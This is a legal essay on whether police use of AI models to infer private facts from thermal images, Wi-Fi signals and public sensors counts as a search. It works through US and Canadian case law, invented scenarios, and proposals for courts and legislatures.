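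In the drone case, the camera still records only outer surfaces, but a model that shows where people sleep, and with whom, reveals intimate details of their lives. Under Tessling, a Canadian court would probably treat using the model as a search if the accused could prove what the model does.

The Crown might well dispute that proof. The model relies on slow temperature changes in the outer surfaces, and an expert could testify that two people in a bedroom warm the wall in much the same way as one person with a heater. If the judge accepted this, the estimate would be just one more piece of supporting information, as the heat picture was in 2004. The householder would then lose because the model was poor, even though police had spent a week trying to find out who was in the bedroom.

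Police already have the aircraft, but they would still have to obtain the model that identifies who is in each room and prove that it works. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) describes programmes in which American police send a drone to an emergency call. By February 2026, according to the reprint of the article in Techdirt's *surveillance drones* collection, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers they need to automate such flights. The Federal Aviation Administration had simplified the process in April 2025, and in the following ten months it issued more waivers than in the previous seven years. Some of these agencies are fire departments, and an agency with a waiver may not have started flying. EFF's *Drones and Robots* lists high-definition live video among the equipment that police drones often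 carry, and many carry thermal cameras too.

These programmes also raise a difficulty that is absent from the invented case. A drone on its way to a call may pass over fifty houses. If it carries only an ordinary camera, *Ciraolo* probably protects the police, as does *Florida v. Riley* (1989), in which the Court found no search when an officer looked into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet. If the thermal camera is running, a strict reading of *Kyllo* makes the flight a search of all fifty homes, because obtaining "any information" about an interior is enough. A court might avoid this result by relying on Scalia's closing version of the rule, which refers to using a device "to explore details of the home". An officer responding to a car crash is not exploring anyone's home, but someone can later use the recording to do so.

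*Ohio Law Sets New Rules for Police Drone Searches, Surveillance* (2026) reports that Ohio police must now get a warrant before using a drone to observe the interior of a home or business, with exceptions such as emergencies. The law goes beyond Kyllo by covering businesses. However, the word "observe" could revive the argument between Scalia and Stevens, since a prosecutor may say that a drone photographing a warm wall has observed only the exterior.

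### The Wi-Fi receiver

The names of the people in a house are information about its interior, and the officer in the van could not learn them just by looking at the building. He might have learned them by watching the door for a month, but as with the melting snow in *Kyllo*, that does not excuse using the sensor. Whether the technology is in general public use is harder to answer, because a court must first decide what counts as "the technology."

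The government has a strong case if the technology is the receiver, since almost every laptop contains a suitable Wi-Fi card. But if the technology is the model, the householder has a strong case, because very few people own a program that can recognise someone from how they disturb radio waves. Kyllo gives no guidance on which one to count, because the Agema 210 was a single device and an officer interpreted its images.

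Applied here, Flaum's question in *Tuggle* about how common cameras are becomes a question about the receiver. Kagan's approach in *Jardines*, which focused on the dog's training, suits an AI model better. Training makes an ordinary animal useful to the police, and a trained model does the same for an ordinary Wi-Fi recording, which is otherwise just rows of numbers. Under her approach, the officer in the van conducts a search.

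That answer may not last, because millions of people can copy a model once it is online, so software spreads much faster than thermal imagers. If a general-purpose chatbot could read a Wi-Fi recording, the receiver and the model would both be in general public use, and the proviso might then remove protection however a court defined the technology. To avoid this result, a judge could rely on Scalia's words "at least where", which leave room to find a search even when a device is common.

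The government could also argue that the household broadcasts these signals itself. But *Katz* withdraws protection only from what people knowingly expose, and hardly anyone knows that a laptop sends out measurements that change when someone crosses the room. The third-party doctrine is also a poor fit, because the laptop sends the measurements to the household's own router, not to a company. A court would therefore probably find a search, though the public-use proviso is the main source of doubt.

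A Canadian court could ignore the number of Wi-Fi cards in the country, since Binnie thought "general public use" too vague to be a test. The court would ask what the police learn from the receiver. A list of who spends the night in a house reveals a great deal about those people's personal lives. *Spencer*, which protected the name behind an internet connection, further strengthens the householder's case.

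The Crown's best argument would again be that the technology does not work well enough. In the Karlsruhe experiment, the network mostly failed to recognise people once the receiver had moved. A judge who follows Binnie and considers only present capability might find that a receiver in a van on the street cannot yet identify anyone. The Crown would then argue that the receiver shows only whether someone is at home. Researchers have detected this from outside without training a model on the building.

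Under *Kyllo*, detecting that someone is home is enough to make the sensing a search. Under *Tessling*, the answer is less clear. A single sensor reading resembles the finding that something in Tessling's house was producing heat, and a passer-by can often tell from the lights that somebody is in. But a month of readings shows when the occupants sleep, work and go away. The dissenters in *Gomboc* would probably call that a set of "informed predictions" about life in the home and require a warrant. Binnie's judgment in *Tessling* does not settle when readings become revealing enough to need one.

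The evidence that these systems work comes from experiments, not police deployments. Detecting someone's presence with cheap equipment is already practical, but identifying strangers in an unfamiliar house is practical only if police can first collect suitable recordings of them.

### The public square

An officer who uses a sensor to learn that a man in his kitchen has a fever conducts a search under Kyllo. If the man walks to a public square, Kyllo no longer protects him, although his fever is just as private there. Stevens's objection that the rule protects only homes is especially strong for health, because people's medical conditions go with them when they leave home.

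An American court would have to fall back on *Katz* and ask whether the man reasonably expected privacy. The police would argue that anyone can see him limp, and that officers may draw conclusions from what they see. This argument is persuasive for gait, but less so for skin temperature, which passers-by cannot see, and for a diagnosis that would take a doctor some time to reach.

The best American argument that this is a search comes from *Chatrie*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated a trip to an AIDS treatment centre as private, even though patients travel there along public streets. If police may not freely learn that someone visited a clinic, it would be odd to let them learn about his illness. Justice Kagan, who wrote the decision, also limited *Knotts*, the case about following a car, to public roads and rudimentary equipment. But *Chatrie* concerned a database of nearly everywhere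 a person had been. Sensors in one square record a stranger for perhaps a minute, so the argument is weak unless the sensors also identify him or link him to other recordings.

*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review, goes further and argues that using AI to analyse video across a city is itself a search. Part of the argument is that a computer, unlike an officer watching a street, picks out an object and then searches a set of stored, labelled images for a match, so even "seeing" a bicycle is an active search.

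This description fits face recognition, which compares a new face with a database of known ones, much better than it fits most trained models. A trained neural network that recognises bicycles normally looks up no stored pictures. Even if it did, searching those pictures would not invade the privacy of the man on the bicycle. The article's argument from scale is stronger. *Jones* and *Carpenter* protect people from tracking that no police force could once have afforded. Software that can find every red hat on thousands of cameras, and follow each one back in time, makes such tracking cheap.

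Police have already built systems on that scale. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes Real-Time Crime Centers, where officers watch live feeds and search recorded footage, and reports more than 32,000 linked cameras in Chicago. Operators can set alerts for a gun, an abandoned bag or movement in an empty park at 2 a.m. Some programs are designed to detect behaviour such as fighting, though they can misclassify a bear hug as an assault. According to the article, no federal, state or local law regulated these centres.

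The 2026 World Cup brought similar monitoring to its host cities. In an article republished by Techdirt, the lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna wrote that governments and companies were monitoring visitors' faces, behaviour, movements and devices. The US government had spent more than $1 billion on security for the tournament. Using this equipment to look for illness would be new, but police could do it by adding software to cameras they already run, and thermal sensors where they wanted to measure skin temperature.

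American judges have anticipated the problem but have not said where the limit is. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal trial judge who thought that linking plate readers into larger networks, or adding AI, might eventually make them too intrusive, but who asked, "But when?" One company already advertises a search tool that lets police look for a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back".

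*Tessling* works better in the square because its test is not limited to the home. Binnie ranked places by how much privacy people can expect in them, from the home at the top to a prison at the bottom, and a public square would not rank high. But in the same judgment, the Supreme Court of Canada said that privacy of the body perhaps has the strongest claim to constitutional protection, partly because it covers things people wish to conceal. Illness is one of those things, and it would be hard to argue that health lies outside the biographical core. *Jarvis*, which protected students from a hidden camera in a school corridor, also helps answer the objection that everyone in the square can see everyone else.

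The Crown could reply that a warm forehead may mean an infection or recent exercise, so the reading might be as "meaningless" as the warm wall in Tessling. It could also cite the passage about public hazards that Binnie took from Stevens, which lists "excessive heat" first among the emissions that officials may detect. A city worried about an epidemic could quote that passage with some force, but the passage is a poor fit for police who want to know which passers-by are ill, since the rest of the list consists of things like smoke, gas and radiation. A Canadian court would probably find a search if the model could detect illness, but might not if it detected only warm skin.

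### The old heat survey

Scalia's rule in Kyllo covers the whole government, so a housing official who takes thermal images of people's homes conducts a search, just as Elliott did, even before police see the images. The survey could still be lawful if the owners agreed to it or if a court found it reasonable, as the Seventh Circuit did with Naperville's collection of smart-meter data.

Police take no new measurement when they run their new model in 2026. The plainest reading of Kyllo treats the measurement, not the inference, as the search, so it would let police learn from an old picture what they would need a warrant to learn by taking a new one.

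A defence lawyer could argue from Scalia's word "obtaining" that police obtained information about the interior in 2026, when they ran the model. In 2023 the city had obtained only the relative warmth of some walls, and nobody had the number of occupied bedrooms until the model was run. This is a fair reading of one sentence, but it is hard to reconcile with Scalia's footnote on inference, and "sense-enhancing technology" describes a camera better than it describes a program working on a stored file.

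The defence has a stronger argument that the handover of the pictures was a search. *Chatrie* held that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to records that Google had made earlier for its own purposes, and the Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly about the aerial pictures of Baltimore. Police who collect the pictures from the housing office also gain access to records of private life. The government would answer that the city already had the pictures and merely moved them from one department to another. *Naperville* weakens that answer, because the court approved the data collection partly because it understood that police could not freely get the data.

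Consent might limit the police as well. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that consent to a search extends only as far as a reasonable person would have understood it to. Someone who agrees to a picture of his roof for an insulation grant has not obviously agreed to let the police count his bedrooms. But if the police took and kept the pictures themselves, the defence has no handover to challenge and must rely on the word "obtaining" or on the cases about testing things that officials already hold.

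Tessling raises a different problem, which is when to judge what the technology can do. Judged by the little that the pictures revealed in 2023, neither the survey nor the later analysis is a search. By 2026 the same pictures reveal how people use their homes. Binnie spoke of the information generated by "existing" technology, which suggests the equipment in use on the day of the flight, but he also said that courts would have to deal with improvements "in light of the facts as they then exist", which suggests the later date.

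There is good reason to use the date of the flight, because officials have to know whether they need a warrant before they take the picture, and they cannot ask a judge to approve a program that nobody has written. But this reason does not apply to the officer who runs the model in 2026, who knows what it can do and has time to apply for a warrant. A court could therefore assess the flight by what was possible in 2023 and the analysis by what was possible in 2026. This is probably the best way to apply Tessling, but it requires the court to treat the analysis as a separate act of the state, and Binnie did not have to decide whether it was.

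Two decisions that Binnie cited support treating it separately. In *R. v. Dyment* (1988), a doctor took a sample of an injured driver's blood for medical reasons and gave it to a police officer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the police had breached section 8. In *R. v. Law* (2002), police recovered a restaurant's stolen safe and copied the business papers inside because an officer suspected tax offences. The Court held that recovering the safe did not entitle them to copy the papers. Under both decisions, police who receive something for one purpose may not use it for another.

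The Crown would point out that blood and business papers were private from the start, whereas *Tessling* held that a house's heat pattern was not. It would say that if the householder had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the picture when the city took it, he had none to lose in 2026. The householder would answer that the Court made that finding about a picture that revealed nothing about the occupant's life. *Bykovets* makes this answer stronger than it would have been in 2004, because it takes into account what information tends to reveal when combined with other data.

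A magistrate might well refuse a warrant in 2026 if the pictures showed that someone had marijuana lamps in 2023, because the evidence would be too old. Other facts, such as who was living with whom, stay relevant longer, and police can use even an old picture to choose whom to watch now.

Local governments collect aerial pictures of homes for purposes other than solving crimes. Bosch (2026), in *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California*, reports that Sonoma County has agreed to get a warrant or the resident's consent for most drone surveillance of homes by its code-enforcement staff. The settlement also sets rules for keeping the data, which matter because future models can't analyze pictures the county has deleted.

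### When the inference is wrong

Suppose the heat survey covered 20,000 houses, 40 of which had marijuana lamps. The model flags 90 percent of those 40 houses and 2 percent of the rest. That makes 36 houses flagged correctly and 399 flagged wrongly, so only about 8 percent of the flagged houses had marijuana lamps.

Errors of this kind do not matter under Kyllo, which is an advantage when the measurement is itself a search. If police had flown the survey in 2026 without a warrant, they would have searched all 20,000 homes, and a household would not need to show that the model was right about it. If the measurement was lawful, the 399 wrongly flagged households have no protection under Kyllo.

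*Tessling* can make matters worse for people whose houses are wrongly flagged, because under Binnie's approach an uncertain result reveals less and so needs less protection. The Crown could defend the model by stressing that it is usually wrong about the houses it flags. Police might then need a warrant to use an accurate model but be free to use an inaccurate one on everyone. *Bykovets* reduces this risk but sets no minimum accuracy.

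Binnie's approach has some merit because a model that is mostly wrong exposes few real secrets. It harms innocent people by throwing suspicion on them, which a judge can deal with when police apply for a warrant. A magistrate who knew the figures in this example would not find a fair probability of crime in a house based on the flag alone. But that safeguard depends on police giving the magistrate the figures. It also comes too late for a household that police have already put under surveillance or questioned at the door, which they can usually do without a warrant.

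Courts tolerate honest mistakes even at the warrant stage. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), officers with a warrant for one flat searched the flat next door because they reasonably believed the whole floor was a single home. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant. Courts might similarly excuse an officer who reasonably trusts a model. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* notes that mistaken face matches have already led to several false arrests.

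A false conclusion about health may never be discovered. If the model in the square records that a man with a sore knee has a neurological disease, he may never face a charge and so may never get to challenge the record. Either test would also be hard to apply to his complaint, because the police have generated a false claim about him and stored it under his name rather than discovered a private fact.

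### When a company does the sensing

Suppose a security company, rather than the police, parks the van in the street. It logs the Wi-Fi signals for its own purposes, identifies the occupants and keeps a list of them. Neither the Fourth Amendment nor section 8 binds the company, however much it learns. The same is true of a drone firm that photographs roofs for insurers, or a shopping centre that checks visitors for fever.

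The Constitution applies again when the police get the list from the company, but how far it applies is uncertain. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information". Police who buy a list that a company offers for sale have not demanded it. Elsewhere in the opinion, Kagan wrote more broadly of police who "acquire" or "access" location records, which could cover a purchase. *Jacobsen* helps the government, because employees of a parcel company had opened a damaged parcel before any agent saw it, and the Court allowed agents to look again at what the employees had found.

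The householder's best argument is that the company was working for the police. A court may treat a private firm as an agent of the state if officers asked for the sensing, paid for it in advance or told the firm where to point its equipment. That argument would cover a van sent out at a detective's request, but it would be harder to apply to a company that collects data indiscriminately and only later sells it to customers, including the police.

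Existing camera networks already make this distinction hard to draw. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes Fusus, a company that plans to link tens of thousands of public and private cameras in a single police centre. A shop owner who joins such a network may have installed his camera years earlier to catch shoplifters. It is hard to say that he was acting for the police when he installed it, even if officers now watch the live feed every day.

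Canadian law gives the householder more protection when the security company's list passes to the police. After *Bykovets*, a detective who asks for the list would probably need a judge's approval, even if the company is willing to share it. The case is harder if the company sends the list without being asked. In either country, the company may go on sensing as before.

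## Which rule should govern inference

Courts could keep *Kyllo* without its public-use proviso, apply *Tessling* as modified by *Spencer* and *Bykovets*, treat running a model as a search in its own right, protect people against aggregation, or leave inference to legislatures. Each option fixes some of the failures that the drone, the Wi-Fi receiver, the public square and the old heat survey exposed. The table compares the first four, which courts could adopt without a new statute.

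| Does it help when... | Kyllo without the proviso | Tessling plus tendency to reveal | Analysis as a search | Protection against aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sensor becomes common? | Yes | Yes | For the analysis only | No |
| a model infers illness in a public square? | No | Probably | Yes, if the rule covers health | Only if police link many sightings |
| a new model reads an old picture? | No | Yes, if the court uses the later date | Yes | Only if police add other records |
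| police combine many weak records? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| the conclusion is false? | Only if the measurement needed a warrant | No | Partly, because a judge can ask for error rates | No |
| a company does the sensing for itself? | No | No | No | No |

### Kyllo without the public-use proviso

A court that dropped the "general public use" proviso would apply the rest of Scalia's test without asking how many people own a thermal drone. It also wouldn't have to decide whether "the technology" in the van is the Wi-Fi card or the model, since it would no longer matter how widely either is used. An officer could work out whether the surveillance would be a search before switching anything on.

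*Chatrie* makes this change easier to defend. The government wanted protection for location records to depend partly on how many people used Google's service. Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, asked what would happen if nearly everyone in one age group used a feature and hardly anyone else did. She also asked how a user or an officer could know the answer in advance. Thermal cameras raise the same problem. If every roofer owns one and nobody else does, it is hard to say whether the cameras are in general public use.

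The lawyer John Wrench's broader theory points the same way. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026), he argues that the Court now applies the *Katz* test in light of certain founding-era principles, and extends older precedents to new situations only when their reasoning fits. If he is right, the proviso is vulnerable, because Scalia took it from *Ciraolo*, which relied on how routine private flights had become, a fact that has little to do with the founding era.

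Stevens's worry about public hazards is the main objection. Suppose a city van measuring methane drives down a street and detects a leak in someone's kitchen. Because the city used technology to learn something about the inside of a home, it has searched that home and probably every other home on the street. The same applies to a team looking for radioactive material. With the proviso, these detectors might one day become common enough to be exempt from the rule.

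But the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Officials who detect a dangerous leak can act at once under the emergency exception. Routine patrols need a different justification, because nobody knows of an emergency yet. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court required warrants for routine housing inspections but let magistrates approve inspections of a whole area based on factors such as the age and condition of the buildings, without evidence about any particular home. A city could get the same kind of approval for a methane survey.

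Exempting hazard detection altogether would be a mistake. In 2005 *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that federal officials had been monitoring radiation without warrants at more than 100 Muslim sites in the Washington area. Although the hazard they were looking for was real, a magistrate might have questioned how they chose the sites.

Dropping the proviso also removes the obvious reason to exempt flashlights and binoculars. Flashlights are still easy to exempt because they show what a passer-by could see through the same window in daylight, so the officer did not need to enter to learn it. Binoculars are harder, since they may let an officer read a letter on a desk that nobody on the pavement could make out. A court would probably have to call that a search, and I see no great harm in it, though police have used binoculars for a long time.

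This answer removes the main doubt about the drone and the Wi-Fi receiver, but it does not help the man in the public square or the households in the old heat survey.

### Tessling and the tendency to reveal

Under *Bykovets*, courts ask what information tends to reveal. The answer can change as software improves, and the question also applies outside the home. It could therefore help both the man in the public square and the households in the old heat survey.

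Officers may struggle to apply a test based on what a technique tends to reveal, because they cannot know in advance what surveillance will turn up, as Kagan stressed in *Chatrie*. But the test concerns what the technique generally reveals, so officers need not predict the results of a particular use. A drug dog's handler knows beforehand what the dog detects, but officers using an AI model may not know what it tends to reveal, because that depends on how well the model works in unfamiliar houses and on what other records the police hold.

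Before buying a model, a police force can find out what facts the model reports and how often it was right in homes that were not in its training data, even if a patrol officer cannot. If the model reports who sleeps where, officers would need approval every time they ran it, whether or not it worked that night. The rule would then be nearly as predictable as *Kyllo*, though somebody would have to revise the assessment as models improved.

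Canadian law can also lower the standard for a less revealing technique instead of dropping the requirement, as Binnie did for sniffer dogs. Bill C-22, a federal bill on police access to data, takes a similar approach. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill fits the Charter, explains that a judge could order a company to hand over subscriber information on reasonable grounds to suspect, while examining the data on a computer would require reasonable grounds to believe. By analogy, police might need only reasonable grounds to suspect for one reading that shows whether anyone is home, but reasonable grounds to believe for a month of readings.

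None of this settles MacKinnon's question of how strong an inference must be. A percentage makes a poor threshold because the probability depends on the neighbourhood as well as the device. Take the invented dialysis detector with a likelihood ratio of 18. In a city where 1 percent of homes have a machine, a flagged home has a 15 percent chance of having one. In a retirement complex where 10 percent do, the chance is 67 percent. With a threshold of 40 percent, running the program would be a search in the complex but not in the surrounding streets. Police would have to know how common the machines were in an area to tell whether they needed a warrant.

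A better test would depend on which fact police use the program to detect, and would leave the program's accuracy to the judge who decides whether to issue a warrant. Police would then gain nothing by choosing an inaccurate program. The Supreme Court of Canada could keep *Tessling*, but it would have to stop treating an ambiguous signal as harmless.

### Treating machine analysis as a search

If running the model is itself a search, police need a warrant to run it on an old thermal survey, even though they take no new images. There is American precedent both for and against treating that analysis as a search.

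The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Jacobsen* that testing the white powder was not a search because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Skinner*, which concerned tests on railway crews after serious accidents, the Court treated the laboratory analysis as a separate intrusion because urine can show whether a worker is epileptic, pregnant or diabetic. It still allowed the tests without warrants because an impaired crew is dangerous. So a court can call analysis a search without always requiring a warrant for it.

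The two cases differ in how much the test could reveal. A program that reports only "marijuana lamps" or nothing looks like the powder test, while one that counts occupied bedrooms looks like the urine test. But unless police delete the thermal images after the first run, they can run a different program on them later, so a court should consider what the stored images can show.

Legalization has also weakened the comparison with *Jacobsen*. Since 2018, Canadian federal law has let adults grow up to four cannabis plants per household, and many American states also allow home growing. In those places, a program that detects grow lamps will identify some people who are growing legally, so it no longer reveals only a crime.

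A caution from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Maryland v. King* fits this answer. The Court approved police use of DNA samples for identification, but noted that analysing the same samples for a predisposition to disease would raise further privacy concerns.

The hard part is distinguishing a model's inference from a detective's reasoning, which all nine justices in *Kyllo* agreed is not a search. Learning from examples doesn't distinguish them, because detectives do that too. Speed matters a great deal when police examine 20,000 houses overnight, but it gives no reason to protect a household when police analyse only that household's picture.

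A better distinction is that a model can find patterns no person could see. The thermal imager made invisible radiation visible, and a model that counts occupied bedrooms from tiny differences in cooling similarly reveals what a person couldn't see in the thermal image. A court could ask whether a trained officer would have reached the same conclusion by looking at the image. No officer could count occupied bedrooms that way, but the two thermographers in *Ishmael* could recognise a growing operation in a recording, so a program that did only that would add little.

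A law against drawing conclusions would also be unenforceable in practice, but a judge can authorise or forbid running a program, because that is an act with a date, an operator and an input.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, an American law professor, has gone furthest in this direction. His *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* treats AI analysis of city-wide video as a search. In *Digital Rummaging* (2024), he argues that courts should again focus on a harm the founders associated with general warrants, officials rummaging through people's private lives. That idea fits a model run on data from every house in a city better than one run on data from a single house.

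Orin Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, proposes a different standard. He would ask what information is "exposed to human observation", expressly or implicitly, and ignore how much raw data passes through the filter. Kerr is influential, and *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy* (Tokson 2026) calls him America's leading Fourth Amendment scholar.

The word "implicitly" matters a great deal in his standard. In the invented survey, the model flagged 435 of 20,000 houses for marijuana lamps. An officer who reads that list also learns that the other 19,565 were not flagged, which lowers their chance of having lamps from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. Hardly anyone would mind. But if the program lists the houses that stood empty on a winter night, the officer also learns that people were at home in all the rest. The second list exposes far more, even though the same amount of data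 passes through the filter.

Kerr's standard is easier to apply than a rule against machine analysis as such, and it partly supports the householder, since nobody saw the number of occupied bedrooms until 2026. But it doesn't cover software that acts on its own conclusions. If a model adds a house to a patrol route or sends a drone, and no officer ever reads the reason, the household is affected even though no person has observed the information. A court that adopted the standard should count such automatic action as exposure.

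A broad rule against machine analysis would also cover ordinary police work, such as sharpening a photograph, sorting a spreadsheet or matching a fingerprint. Courts could avoid this with a narrower rule that if police would need a warrant to measure a fact today, they also need one to compute it from data they already hold. Police could still match fingerprints without a warrant, but they would need one to run a new model on old thermal images if it revealed such a fact.

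Bill C-22 suggests that a second authorisation of this kind is workable. As Department of Justice Canada describes it, a judge could issue a separate warrant to examine data on a computer system already in police possession. The judge could attach conditions, and police would have to give the person under investigation a copy of the warrant, though a judge could extend the deadline for doing so by up to three years. The provision seems designed for seized laptops and phones, not for a heat survey on the police's own server. Still, it separates having data from examining it, which the Court did not have to do in *Kyllo*.

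### Protecting against aggregation

Police can learn a great deal from records that each reveal little, as the dialysis example showed. The *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, describes how one search can also lead to the next. Phone data places a person at a scene, camera footage shows the person's route away and an object they carried, and an image search finds other people who came into contact with the object. A judge who reviews only one of these steps may see nothing alarming.

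A U.S. federal appeals court, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, approved the use of a pole camera but saw possible constitutional problems if police combined such footage with facial recognition, automated tracking or AI.

Kerr thinks courts can't draw a line based on aggregation. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he urged them to reject that approach and keep judging each investigative step separately. Otherwise, he argued, they would have to decide how long surveillance may last, which methods count, how to combine methods and what remedy to give. In a footnote in *Chatrie*, Kagan similarly asked whether police would get twice as much data if federal and state investigators each pursued the same crime.

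The remedy is especially awkward. Alito suggested in his dissent in *Chatrie* that if police had tracked someone into a private place, a court should exclude that part of the record and keep the rest, as in *Karo*. That works for a journey with separate legs, but not for a conclusion drawn from ten records together, because no single record contains the conclusion.

One reply is to regulate the linking of records by police. Joining meter readings, Wi-Fi logs and thermal images by address is a definite act, so a rule could require approval for it without counting days or data sets. But a detective who compares an electricity bill with an informant's tip also links two records about one address, and few people would want to require a warrant for that. The rule would therefore need to list the data it covers. Christopher Slobogin, another American law professor, has proposed setting fixed time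 limits by statute, which would at least give officers clear limits. Time limits are better suited to long use of one device, such as a camera on a pole, than to a dozen sensors used once each.

*Chatrie* offers a simpler solution. Kagan protected all phone location records, however brief, because the whole database was so revealing. A court could do the same for household sensor data that lets police reconstruct when people are home and what they do there. Aggregation would be the judge's reason for protecting that kind of data, and police would not have to calculate it during an investigation. Kerr's objection would then lose most of its force.

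Harmless records of other kinds would stay unprotected, and police could still combine them. This answer also does not help people about whom a model draws false conclusions, and combining records can multiply errors as well as evidence.

### Leaving inference to legislatures

Stevens wanted legislators to deal with future devices. Alito made a similar point in *Chatrie*, writing that even after *Katz*, legislatures had kept the primary responsibility for regulating new investigative technology. Statutes can also bind private companies, require tests of accuracy and set dates for deleting data, which constitutional rulings can't do well.

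In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that machine learning defeats privacy laws built on individual control, because people can't tell which innocuous data will turn out to be revealing, and a model trained on some people can draw conclusions about others. For example, a householder who refuses to share appliance data is still exposed to inferences from a model trained on the data of neighbours who agreed. She would therefore regulate both the data and the relationships between the organisations that collect it and those that process it.

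*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, addresses false conclusions more directly than any of the constitutional answers. It proposes that an organisation should have to justify a high-risk inference about someone before drawing it, by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards. This would help the man with a sore knee whom a model recorded as having a neurological disease, provided he found out about the record. He would not find out during a secret investigation, so a judge or regulator would have to examine the justification in his place.

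European law already treats some data as sensitive because of what can be inferred from it. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations, including their partners' names, were published online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. These rulings resemble *Bykovets* in that what the data can reveal matters before anyone infers it. The drawback is that if electricity readings can reveal dialysis, a power company may be holding health data about every customer.

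These rulings concerned general data protection law, which does not cover police investigations. A separate EU directive lets police process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. That directive describes sensitive data in similar terms, so the same reasoning could apply to police.

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of inference about people since February 2025, but those bans probably don't cover a model used to detect illness in a public square. The Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but this list doesn't include health. Its ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

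The other three invented uses also fall outside the Act's bans, which legislators wrote with faces and bodies in mind rather than sensors aimed at houses. The temperature of a wall describes a building, not a body, so the bans on biometric inference probably don't cover the drone or the heat survey. The Act also restricts live biometric identification by police, but only in places open to the public, and the Wi-Fi receiver identifies people at home. Other parts of the Act regulate police systems without banning them.

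California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers may ask to see inferences a business has generated internally, even from public information. If a security company parked the van and was large enough for the law to apply, the occupants could demand to see its inferences about them. They could not demand this from the police, because the law covers businesses.

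Canada's Bill C-22 would give police new powers along with some new limits. The House of Commons passed it on June 18, 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *Lawful Access Act, 2026*, 2026). The Senate passed an amended version on December 3 by 58 votes to 6 (Geist, *I Obviously Believe It Can*, 2026), so the bill returned to the House and was not yet law in early December.

The government's account of the bill does not address inference from sensors, but two clauses could affect it. Police would need no warrant to act on information that someone gives them voluntarily or that is available to the public. Department of Justice Canada reasons that a voluntary disclosure involves no state action. That would help police if a sensing company sent them its list unasked, the situation that worried the majority in *Bykovets*. A prosecutor might also argue that heat and Wi-Fi signals reaching the street are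 available to the public. The argument is weak because the department says only that people "usually" lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in public information, and a statute cannot remove the protection of section 8.

The bill would also make more data available for analysis by requiring some service providers to retain metadata, which is data about communications rather than their content. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that a Senate committee defeated an amendment that would have limited retention to data that providers already collect. Despite the government's opposition, the committee did add a requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate.

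The Trump administration published a national AI framework in March 2026. According to *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, by Ali Ansari in The Regulatory Review, its four pages of recommendations to Congress never mention the Fourth Amendment. They propose that federal law override state AI laws. Ansari fears that states would lose their limits on police use of AI and get nothing in return. The framework has no legal force, so the effect on state laws depends on what Congress enacts. Ohio's warrant rule for drones might not be overridden, since it regulates a police tactic and may not count as an AI law.

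Ansari would have Congress require a judge's approval at each stage of a search that starts with a pattern and works back to people. Congress would also limit these searches to serious felonies and make police delete unlawfully collected data. For the heat survey, a judge might first approve running the model, then releasing addresses, and then watching particular homes. Police would have to show the error rates before they received any addresses.

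Government purchases of personal data from companies need a rule too, because constitutional law does not clearly cover them. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would limit these purchases, by 219 to 199, but it stalled in the Senate. Kerr would leave purchases of private online data outside the Fourth Amendment. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his book, objects that he overlooks surveillance that happens outside criminal investigations or that police tend to hide from judges. This objection is serious for household sensing, where most of the people measured will never be charged with a crime.

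Legislatures are slow, and their record so far gives little reason to rely on them alone. The main American statute on stored electronic communications dates from 1986. The European bans don't cover the sensors, and the Californian law doesn't apply to the police. Yet court rulings and statutes have often complemented each other. Congress passed detailed rules for wiretaps in 1968, a year after *Katz*, and the 1986 statute protected some records that might have been unprotected under the third-party doctrine.

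The same division of work between courts and legislatures would suit inference. A court can require police to get a warrant before they infer what they would need a warrant to measure directly, but only a legislature is likely to make police log every run of a model, including the model's version, input and known error rates. Without that log, a defendant may never be able to prove that police ran the model.
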